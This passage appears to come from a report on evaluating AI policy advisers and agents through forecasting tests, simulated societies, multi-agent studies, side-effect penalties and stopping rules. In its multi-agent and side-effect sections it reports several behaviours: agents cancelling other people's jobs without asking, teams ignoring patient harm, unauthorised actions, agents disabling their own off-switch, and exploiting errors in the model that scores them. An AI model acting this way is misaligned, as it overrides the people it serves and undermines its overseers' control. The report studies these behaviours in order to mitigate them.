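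Tests that use recent outcomes miss slow harms, which have not had time to appear. If a model's training data ended in late 2025, a test in late 2026 can cover only a year of new results. That might be long enough for a harm like China's swarms of insects, but not for one like the Greek rubella epidemic, which took about 18 years to appear. To test whether a model can foresee slow harms, researchers would need either unpublished results from an old programme or a model trained only on text from before the programme began.

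The wording of a question can also give away the answer. A forecaster asked what removing cats from Macquarie Island would do to its rabbits already knows to consider rabbits, which was the hardest part of the problem. Pre-registrations help because researchers write them before they know the results. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) applies the same principle to 1,260 policies on AI, giving models only evidence from before each decision.

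A test also needs successes and null results, because an adviser that always predicted a backfire would score 100% on a test made up only of backfires. In crime prevention, only 3.4% of measured effects were backfires. At that rate, an adviser that never predicted one would be right 96.6% of the time, and researchers would need about 880 cases to include 30 backfires, so they will probably have to add extra backfires to the test.

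Adding backfires makes warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice. Suppose that half the cases in a test are backfires, and that an adviser warns about 80% of them and about 20% of the others. In the test, 80% of its warnings are correct. If only 3.4% of real policies backfire, the share of correct warnings is

(0.8 × 0.034) ÷ (0.8 × 0.034 + 0.2 × 0.966)

or about 12%. Seven out of eight warnings would be false alarms. A warning like that could justify a closer look or a pilot, but seldom abandoning the policy.

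Advisers should give probabilities, because a yes or no hides how confident they are. If a policy backfires, an adviser that put the risk at 45% was much less wrong than one that put it at 5%. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the policy backfired and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The first adviser scores about 0.30 and the second about 0.90.

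With probabilities, evaluators can also check calibration, meaning whether policies given a 10% risk backfire about 10% of the time. This takes many cases, because even with 100 such forecasts from a perfectly calibrated adviser, the number of backfires could easily be anywhere from 4 to 16. Calibration alone is also not enough. An adviser that gave every policy a 3.4% risk would be well calibrated and have a Brier score of about 0.033, but it could not tell a dangerous policy from a safe one. A useful adviser needs a lower Brier score than that on a realistic mix of cases.

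Scientists still disagree about whether badger culling increased tuberculosis in the surrounding areas, so a test that marks one answer as correct would partly measure whether a model agrees with that side. Researchers can report disputed cases separately, or ask about something both sides accept, such as the number of confirmed tuberculosis breakdowns in the rings around the culled areas. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* separates official outcomes, such as whether a policy passed, from assessments in expert analyses. This distinction matters because a model can predict an expert's assessment without predicting what the policy did.

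Even a test that met all these conditions would reveal little about forecasts of system-wide measures, because most trials cover measures of limited scope. Cases like the polio vaccine switch are too rare to calculate a meaningful score. But researchers can test forecasts of the steps that such a measure depends on. In the polio case, comparing a forecast of how many children the next vaccination campaign would reach with the actual number could have shown within months whether the planners were right to count on strong responses to outbreaks.

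## Testing AI agents in simulated societies

Researchers can test an AI adviser by comparing its forecasts with what happened. But an AI policy agent acts, observes the response and acts again, so testing it requires a population that responds to its actions. Testing it on real people risks causing the harm the test is meant to find, so researchers build simulated societies.

A simulated society consists of a population, a policy agent and a score. Members of the population may follow fixed rules, learn by trial and error, or be language models playing people. The policy agent controls something that affects them, such as a tax rate or a fishing quota. The score measures how well the society has done by the end. Researchers can also run the same society without the policy agent to see what would have happened without its intervention, a comparison that real cases lack.

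### A fishery with three quotas

Suppose an agent sets the quota for a fishery that can hold a stock of at most 100. If the stock is S, it grows each year by

0.5S(1 − S/100)

and boats then catch the quota. Growth is slow when few fish are left to breed and when the sea is nearly full. It peaks at 12.5, when the stock is 50.

The stock holds steady when its growth equals the quota. With a quota of 12, this happens at 60 and at 40. If the stock drifts a little above or below 60, it returns. If it falls below the threshold of 40, fish are caught faster than they are replaced, and the stock shrinks until none are left. With a quota of 10, the stock settles near 72 and can recover from any level above about 28. A quota of 13 exceeds the maximum growth, so the stock slowly runs out.

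The table gives the total catch from a starting stock of 60. The shock is a disease that kills 25 units of fish at the end of year 10.

| Quota | 10 years, no shock | 50 years, no shock | 50 years, one shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 12 | 120 | 600 | 282 |
| 13 | 130 | 577 | 198 |

The short test ranks the quotas in exactly the wrong order for a sea where disease can strike. In a longer test, the quota of 13 empties the sea in year 45, and 12 looks best. Only a test that includes the shock shows how close 12 is to the threshold.

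The outcome also depends on what the agent measures. With a quota of 12, boats still catch 12 a year for 13 years after the shock, so an agent that tracked only the catch would not detect the decline until the fish were almost gone. An agent that counted fish could save the stock by cutting the quota to 10, but only if it did so within about seven years of the shock.

### Taxes, lakes and news feeds

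*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known early simulation of this kind. An AI planner set income taxes in a small economy whose members gathered materials, traded and built houses. The members also learned, and found ways to reduce their tax bills. With four members, the planner's taxes scored 8% higher on welfare than taxes based on the Saez formula, a standard result in tax theory, and 12% higher on a measure that combined equality and productivity.

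The advantage may not carry over to people. An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported that the AI's taxes balanced equality and productivity 16% better than the Saez formula in simulation. With human participants recruited online, the two balanced them about equally well, although the AI's taxes did better on another measure of welfare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking holds only if people do not respond in ways the simulation leaves out. Emigration would be one such response. Zheng and his co-authors warn against applying their results to real economies.

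*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a test with no policy agent, in which the population has to restrain itself. In one setting, five language-model agents fished a lake that held up to 100 tons. Each month the agents chose their catches privately and then talked, and the remaining fish doubled, up to the limit. The agents could take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, but the stock collapsed if it fell below 5 tons. Across this and two similar settings, the best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53% of runs, and most models never did. Adding a selfish newcomer cut GPT-4o's rate to 33%.

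Those models are long out of date. The lake also recovers quickly, and would refill from 10 tons in four months if everyone stopped fishing. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) is a harsher successor in which agents write and vote on their own rules. This raised the survival rate of intact groups by 22.5 percentage points when resources were plentiful, but made no difference when there was too little to keep everyone alive. A test without scarcity would have made these rules look more reliable than they were.

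Survival alone is a crude measure of how well a simulated society works. *Emergence World* (2026) also has a category for societies in which everyone survives but nobody coordinates or votes on proposals.

*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the simulation closest to the Facebook case. It uses language models trained on posts from X and Weibo to play 1,000 users. A policy agent controls what these users see and learns which settings best serve a goal, such as more contact between people with opposing views. Because the users can reply, repost, and follow or unfollow one another, the simulation can capture changes in what everyone posts, which experiments on individual users miss.

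However, the simulated users could not leave the platform. A language model also judged their opinions, so the agent could learn to score well by exploiting the model's errors. Even if simulated users behave realistically under the existing feed, they may respond unrealistically to a new one.

### Seeing a delayed harm and acting on it

Management games test how agents cope with delay. In the beer game, which business schools have used since the 1960s, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order stock from the next one up. Deliveries take about two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. When players run short, they order more, forget what is already on its way, and order again. This can produce the bullwhip effect, in which a small change in demand causes large swings at the factory. According to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*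 (2026), language models also fail to count all the stock on its way.

AI agents can do well on average but vary widely between runs, even when demand is identical. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with teams of students. But while GPT-5 mini's average cost over 30 runs was 3,927, its worst run cost 8,644. Majority voting did not make another model more consistent, even with 100 answers per order. A spending limit worked better, reducing GPT-5 mini's average cost by 25%.

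*MANGO Arena* (2026) reports a worse result for language models. They scored below simple scripted policies in five of six comparisons in a simulated supply chain that a fire sometimes disrupts. The two results are compatible because students are easier to beat than a good formula. A government considering an AI agent could often use a simple rule instead, so tests should include one for comparison.

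In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) compared 16 leading models with a fixed buying rule and a scripted expert. Each model ran the buying desk of a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days. In some versions, customers who received short deliveries cut their orders weeks later. The records also showed only what customers had bought, so they left out sales lost to empty shelves. Only three models earned more on average than the fixed rule. The best, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, compared with $6,412 for the rule and $10,795 for the expert.

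The models often identified a problem without fixing it. Nine models played 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. The models linked falling orders to their own shortfalls in 69 of these quarters, but in only 12 of those 69 did they protect all their customers within three days of making the link. In 50 other episodes, two models noted that they should restock but usually did not order enough. When the researchers replayed these episodes with the noted orders placed, the business did better. A test that only asked the models for a diagnosis would have missed this weakness.

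An agent can also act too soon. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model set taxes for 100 simulated workers, who took about 120 steps to adjust to new rates. Welfare reached 62% of the best achievable level when the model changed taxes every 8 steps, compared with 90% when it waited 128. With the shorter interval, the model evaluated its taxes before workers had fully responded, much as the first assessments of the polio vaccine switch came before the virus had time to spread.

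### When several agents share the work

An agent that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals.

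Teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model, mostly sacrificed more safety than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, missing about 16 more of the 28 patients. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the models tested, so neither a model's ability nor its behaviour alone predicts how a team of its copies will behave.

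Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program, checked the whole less often, and more often ignored harm or left it for others to address. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification. The researchers tested only Anthropic models. They also chose the sepsis task because earlier work had found a gap there, so the typical gap may be smaller.

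*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different people. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they could not. Larger groups were also more passive. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of 4 to 10% in groups of 16.

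GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it. Selecting agents by the group's score alone would therefore have favoured the ones that overrode other users.

Which remedy worked depended on the setting. A team leader helped with the computing budget, but when agents arranged group meals and trips, letting only a leader check out worked about as well as rerunning the failed attempts. In a simulated clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%, so teams don't always do worse.

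Copies of one model can also fail by all doing the same thing. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete eight jobs only by dividing their requests between two resources. When all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to one resource and completed six jobs. Nine of the 24 groups completed all eight when each agent saw a different number. A simulation that uses one model for every agent may exaggerate how uniformly people would respond.

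### Penalising side effects

Instead of listing every harm an agent should avoid, designers can penalise it for changing the world in ways that are hard to undo. One version, relative reachability, comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In simplified notation, the agent receives

r − (β/N) Σ max(0, R′ᵢ − Rᵢ)

Here r is the reward for the task, N is the number of states the world could be in, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Rᵢ measures how easily the agent can now bring about state i, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. R′ᵢ measures how easily it could now bring about that state if it had done nothing at the last step. The sum runs over all the states.

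Suppose a fishery has five possible stock levels, 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and the time needed to reach each one does not matter. Fishing the stock down from 75 to 50 incurs no penalty, because the fish can grow back. Fishing it down to zero incurs a penalty of 0.8β, because four of the five levels can never be reached again.

Designers must choose the comparison state carefully. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent in a sushi restaurant that is penalised for any irreversible change from the starting state, so it takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it. Another agent, judged against a world in which it never acted, earns its reward by rescuing a vase from the belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks as it would have anyway. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems but creates another. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in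 *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that an agent driving a car might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive choice. Stopping a vaccination programme halfway could be a similar mistake.

A related method, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. It penalises gains as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), agents penalised only for losses disabled their own off-switch, because staying on did not reduce their ability to pursue any of the other goals. But counting gains means the method also penalises some improvements.

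*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested this method in SafeLife, a grid game in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earns points for making or removing certain patterns. Its side-effect score measures how much the other patterns differ from how they would have looked without the agent. In a task with random growth, the penalty cut side effects by 61% and the agent earned 11% more reward. In another task, the penalty cut side effects by only a quarter. When the penalty was large enough, the agent stopped moving.

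These methods can penalise useful change because some of the best interventions are irreversible by design. Eradicating polio, or the rabbits on Macquarie Island, permanently rules out many states of the world. Designers can reduce β to allow such changes, but they must judge in advance how much irreversible change the goal justifies. These methods also rely on the agent to predict the effects of its actions, so a harm missing from its model incurs no penalty.

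Language-model agents need some restraint of this kind. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 11 models took unauthorised actions, such as contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of runs on office tasks. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do each other favours that risked harming an absent team. A penalty cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours that agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Telling agents what their earlier actions had broken seemed to help them find safer ways to cooperate.

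### Useful to planners, but poorly validated

Supporters of simulations argue that planners can learn from them even if the predictions are unreliable. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025), researchers worked with a university's emergency team for more than a year, simulating a graduation ceremony with 13,000 language-model agents. The team used the results to train volunteers and plan evacuations. In *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, five emergency planners changed announcements, exits and threats while a simulation ran, and found previously unnoticed weaknesses in their plans. Both studies show that planners found the simulations useful, but neither shows that real evacuations went better.

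*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) similarly argues that simplified simulations are useful because researchers can change one part of a system at a time to test an idea about a feedback loop, without claiming to predict what a real system will do.

Critics worry that vivid simulations will give officials misplaced confidence. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* cites a review of 35 studies of simulated agents, 15 of which evaluated the agents only by whether their behaviour looked plausible. In the paper's own tests, one model asked about all the groups a policy affected predicted who would gain or lose better than a simulation with a separate agent for each group.

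Simulated people may also be too suggestible. In the same paper, agents took one action 5.8% of the time by default and 35.5% of the time after a partner argued for it. Listing it as an option, with no argument, raised this to 40.5%. If designers list a response they fear, they may therefore make it look more common than it would be in reality, but if they don't list it, they may never see it.

The critics are right to object to using simulations to approve a policy, since approval depends on an accurate prediction. Using simulations to look for weaknesses is easier to defend, because planners can check for themselves whether a reported weakness, such as a blocked exit, is a real problem.

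Even then, a simulator cannot reveal a backfire if it omits the response that causes it. Suppose boats in the fishery land some fish without reporting them. With a quota of 12, an unreported catch of just over 4% would push the total above 12.5 and eventually wipe out the fish. A simulation in which every boat obeyed the quota would never show this. Designers can at least calculate how much cheating each quota could withstand without another shock. A quota of 10 could withstand 25%, which is a reason to prefer it even if nobody knows how much boats cheat.

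## Trials, monitoring and stopping rules for AI-driven interventions

Planners still have to try a policy on real people, however useful the simulation is. They can limit the harm by starting small, measuring the right things and being ready to stop. Economists and ecologists already use some of the methods for this, but others are still proposals, especially for AI policy agents.

### Listing the possible responses

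The most systematic checklist for anticipating harm is CONSEQUENT, which Stratil, Biallas and colleagues designed for public health in *Development of an overarching framework for anticipating and assessing adverse and other unintended consequences* (2024). It lists eight areas where harm could appear: health, the health system, human rights, acceptability and adherence, equity, social life and institutions, the economy, and the environment. It also lists eight mechanisms that could cause harm, such as changes in behaviour, social norms or markets.

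Planners first draw a diagram of how the intervention should work, then use the two lists to add ways it could go wrong. Next they identify groups it might affect differently, read studies of similar interventions, and consult the people affected, including opponents.

Stratil and colleagues built the framework from 18 conceptual papers and 15 systematic reviews, then tried it on four reviews that team members had worked on. They had not yet tested it with decision-makers, so nobody knows whether it helps decision-makers predict harm. The environmental heading might have led Bangladesh's planners to ask about groundwater, but they would have had to think of testing for arsenic themselves. The framework also includes the unsupported story of people breeding cobras for a bounty.

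It would also help to give each predicted response to an intervention a probability, a date and a way to measure it, though this is a proposal rather than established practice. For an AI agent that sets fishing quotas, planners might put a 30% chance on boats hiding more than 4% of their catch within two years. Inspectors could later check whether this happened, and a Brier score would measure how accurate the planners' probabilities were.

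An AI adviser could draft the list of possible harms, but people should write their own list before they see the AI's. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) found that language models narrow the range of solutions they suggest for problems such as climate change and homelessness, and that specialised training only partly corrects this. They may also narrow the range of harms they list.

### Different shares in different places

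Some interventions, such as a change to a news feed, also affect people who do not receive them. Researchers can test these with two-stage randomisation. They randomly assign each area a share of people to treat, then randomly choose which people in that area to treat.

In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) used this design to test job-placement help for young, educated job seekers in France. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible people to treat: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. In an earlier version (2012), they reported that after eight months, unemployed people assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But the gains did not last and seem to have come partly at the expense of other job seekers, particularly where jobs were scarce, so the programme had very little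 net benefit.

Let s be the share treated, T(s) the average outcome of treated people, and U(s) the average outcome of untreated people in the same areas. U(0) is the average in areas where nobody was treated. Then

direct effect = T(s) − U(s)

spillover = U(s) − U(0)

overall effect = sT(s) + (1 − s)U(s) − U(0)

*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes a Kenyan trial that gave about $400 to half the households in some villages. Three years later, recipients were consuming $235 a month, their untreated neighbours $188, and households in villages without transfers $217. The direct effect was $47 and the spillover onto neighbours was −$29. The overall effect was 0.5 × 235 + 0.5 × 188 − 217, or about −$6, which Aronow and colleagues treat as little difference. A trial that compared recipients only with their untreated neighbours would have found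 a gain of $47. One trial cannot settle whether cash transfers usually hurt neighbours, but this one shows how large the error from ignoring spillovers can be.

The method is well established, and *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) lists studies of cash transfers, school vouchers, job placement and loans that have used it. A newer statistical test could also make it a check on harm. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu and Shaikh, 2026) shows how to test the hypothesis that every untreated person's spillover stays below a limit set in advance. If the outcome is lost income and the limit is $20 a month, rejecting the hypothesis is evidence that at least one untreated person lost more than that to spillover. Failing to reject it does not prove that nobody did, because the trial may have been too small to detect it.

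Critics object that trials miss effects that appear only at full scale. Aronow and colleagues accept that treating half of each village may not reveal what would happen if everyone were treated. Treating different shares of people in different areas helps, especially if some areas treat everyone. Testing several shares also matters because harm does not always grow steadily with the share treated. In the simple rubella model with an R₀ of 10, vaccinating half of children does harm, but vaccinating 80% does good.

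But even when a whole town is treated, the rest of the country is not, so the trial misses changes in national prices or politics that a national launch might cause. For a news feed, the trial areas would have to be whole countries or language communities, and there are few of those. Having too few areas also weakened the badger trial. A trial can therefore give good warning of local spillovers, but a national launch still needs monitoring.

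### What to measure, and for how long

Monitoring should last longer than the slowest harm that planners have reason to expect would take to appear. For a vaccine that shifts infection to later ages, that means decades. Governments rarely wait so long, and participants in the workshop held by Oliver and colleagues said that evidence often arrives after policy thinking has moved on.

Planners can spot a developing harm earlier by measuring a step that leads to it. In Greece, the share of pregnant women susceptible to rubella had doubled by the later 1980s, years before the 1993 epidemic. Planners should also measure outcomes that the intervention is not meant to change, such as diarrhoea in a campaign against arsenic. They should start measuring before the intervention begins, so that they have a baseline.

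Ecologists have looked for a more general warning sign that doesn't require knowledge of the mechanism. As a system approaches some kinds of threshold, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. The effects of these disturbances accumulate, so the system varies more and successive measurements become more strongly correlated.

The simulated fishery described earlier shows why. If the stock is slightly above or below its steady level S, a share φ of the gap remains a year later, where φ = 1.5 − 0.01S. If random yearly changes have variance σ², the stock's variance is

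σ² ÷ (1 − φ²)

With a quota of 10, the stock settles near 72, φ is 0.78 and the variance is 2.5σ². With a quota of 12, it settles at 60, φ is 0.9 and the variance is 5.3σ². The variance roughly doubles as the fishery moves closer to collapse, although the catch still looks healthy. However, this rise in variance would not predict a sudden disease that killed a quarter of the fish.

Early warning signals have worked in some experiments. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes a Wisconsin lake where researchers gradually increased predation on fish. Variance and autocorrelation (the resemblance between successive measurements) rose as the lake approached a shift.

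Early warning signals have done much worse in ordinary monitoring. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested them on plankton records from nine lakes and found that most did no better than chance. In monthly data, one version of a machine-learning detector caught 92% of the transitions but also raised false alarms in 80% of the series without one. The study had 44 series with a transition and 242 without, so about 17% of the detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if it raised an alarm for every series. Another version raised fewer false alarms but caught only 12% of the transitions.

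Many abrupt changes do not involve the kind of threshold that early warning signals are meant to detect. Jäger and Füllsack (2019) point out in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* that other systems always show the signals without ever reaching such a threshold. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable parts of a system can also mask the signals until the system is very close to the threshold.

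A study of ten beehives suggests that simpler measures may work better than the standard early-warning signals, variance and autocorrelation. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) compared five colonies that collapsed from mite infestation with five that survived. They scored each indicator on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On daily data, variance in hive temperature scored 0.32, autocorrelation scored 0.48, and a fall in average temperature scored 0.57. On more frequent data, the scores were 0.53, 0.38 and 0.66. In simulations, the standard signals took about four years of data to become reliable, which is far too long for a beekeeper to wait.

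Ten hives are too few to give precise scores, but the lake study supports the same conclusion. Rising variance is probably even harder to interpret in societies, where laws, prices and habits keep changing for other reasons. It may justify a closer look at a policy, but planners should rely mainly on direct measures of the harms they listed.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping rule specifies in advance what result will end an intervention. According to the University of Virginia's *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*, ecologists tested one by gradually adding nutrients to a whole lake until it crossed warning limits they had set beforehand, then stopping. The algae quickly declined, while a large bloom formed in a second lake that kept receiving nutrients. The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom. This was an easy case because the researchers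 controlled the cause and nobody lost anything when they stopped.

Policies are harder to stop, so the polio evaluators want the next vaccine withdrawal to have a definition of failure and a plan for restoring the vaccine. A workable stopping rule for an AI policy agent would specify what to measure, the limit, when to check, and what the agent must go back to. For example, an agent that manages cash transfers might have to return to the previous rules if, at two checks in a row, neighbours who received no cash consume more than $20 a month less than people in comparison villages.

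Someone other than the operator should control the stopping rule and collect the data. An operator may protect a faulty measure, as Facebook did, and an AI agent rewarded for that measure would have no incentive to do better. Large drug trials often have an independent committee that can recommend stopping early. Giving an outside body that power over an AI policy agent is an untested proposal, and the body could be slow or open to political pressure.

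Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a harmless intervention has a 5% chance of failing each monthly check, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Lowering the chance to 0.4% per check reduces the yearly figure to about 5%, but real harm then takes longer to detect. The stopping rule therefore has to include the number of checks, particularly for an agent that receives new data every day.

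Caution also has victims, as the 80% rule for rubella vaccine showed. Suppose a policy has a probability p of doing harm H a year and otherwise brings a benefit B a year. A pilot delays the policy by t years but reliably reveals any harm, which would otherwise continue for L years before anyone stopped it. The pilot is worth the delay if

pHL > (1 − p)Bt

If p is 3.4%, as in crime prevention, and H equals B, a one-year pilot is worthwhile only if the harm would otherwise last more than 28 years. If p is 20%, the threshold is four years. So the risk of a backfire alone does not justify delaying every policy, though a pilot may also save money by showing that a policy does nothing. The case for a pilot is much stronger when the harm would be large or hard to reverse. When a government can reach only some districts in the first year anyway, choosing them at random provides a comparison without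 extra delay.

### Agents that adjust and predictions that change outcomes

If an AI policy agent changes its policy before people have fully responded, as the simulated tax-setter did, no version lasts long enough to evaluate. Researchers can freeze the policy during the trial, or let the agent keep adjusting it in some areas and compare those with areas under a fixed rule. Freezing makes it easier to measure the effect of one policy, but only the comparison tests the adjusting agent that the government would use.

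The agent's predictions can also change what they predict. Merton described this for human forecasters, and Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave it a mathematical form. Let θ be a model's settings, D(θ) the data that result when people use that model, and ℓ(z; θ) its error on a case z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ*)

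In other words, no other model would have predicted better in the world that this one helped to create.

Suppose people take more care when a health agency forecasts more flu, so that a forecast of x cases leads to 100 − 0.5x cases. A forecast of 100 leads to 50 cases, and a forecast of 50 then leads to 75. If the agency keeps using the latest case count as its next forecast, the forecast settles at about 67, where it is correct. If people react more strongly, so that a forecast of x leads to 100 − 1.2x cases, a forecast of about 45 would be correct, but repeated updating moves away from it. A forecast of 50 leads to 40 cases, then 52, then about 38. Retraining an agent on new data can therefore make it less accurate if people respond strongly enough.

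A stable prediction can still be harmful. Suppose an AI adviser predicts that a district will decline, so the government stops investing there. If the district then declines, the prediction was accurate but also caused the harm. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that keep learning will converge to stability, so an agent could settle into such a pattern just by learning well.

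*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers self-defeating predictions. These make warnings hard to score, because a warning that leads officials to prevent the harm will look like a false alarm. An AI adviser should therefore state what it expects if the policy goes ahead unchanged. Where it is safe and fair, officials could also act on predictions in some randomly chosen areas but not in others.

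### When many governments consult the same models

Consulting several AI advisers helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

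Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. On one set of questions, each was right more than 90% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

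n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which here is only 1.4. Adding weaker models can provide more independent evidence without improving the verdict. A mixed group of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three strong models.

Forecasts are closer to policy advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between three older models on 568 questions about real events. This figure overstates the problem, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without having influenced each other. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus, but the test would probably have missed a small effect.

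Copies of one model add little independent judgment. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the best teams combine accurate models that make different mistakes.

Some researchers think the concern is exaggerated. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappears, and sometimes reverses, after accounting for how hard each question is. But they also found that this adjustment can hide real similarity if all the models compared are alike. A government is no safer when its AI advisers all fail because a question is hard than when they fail because of shared training, but switching to another model is less likely to help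 in the first case.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that most objections to everyone using the same algorithm fail or are not decisive. They accept that using several algorithms gives better information if each is as good as the single one. So a government should not choose a worse AI adviser just to avoid using the same one as others.

It matters more whether governments act on the same advice at the same time. Suppose 20 governments each have a 5% chance of receiving bad advice. The expected number that receive it is one, whether or not they share a model. If they use independent advisers and one government makes a mistake, the others can see what went wrong. If they share a model that gives them all the same advice, there is a 5% chance that all 20 make the mistake together, leaving no country for comparison. They could still use the best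 model and avoid this by adopting the policy in stages, in random order, with enough time between stages for the expected harms to appear.
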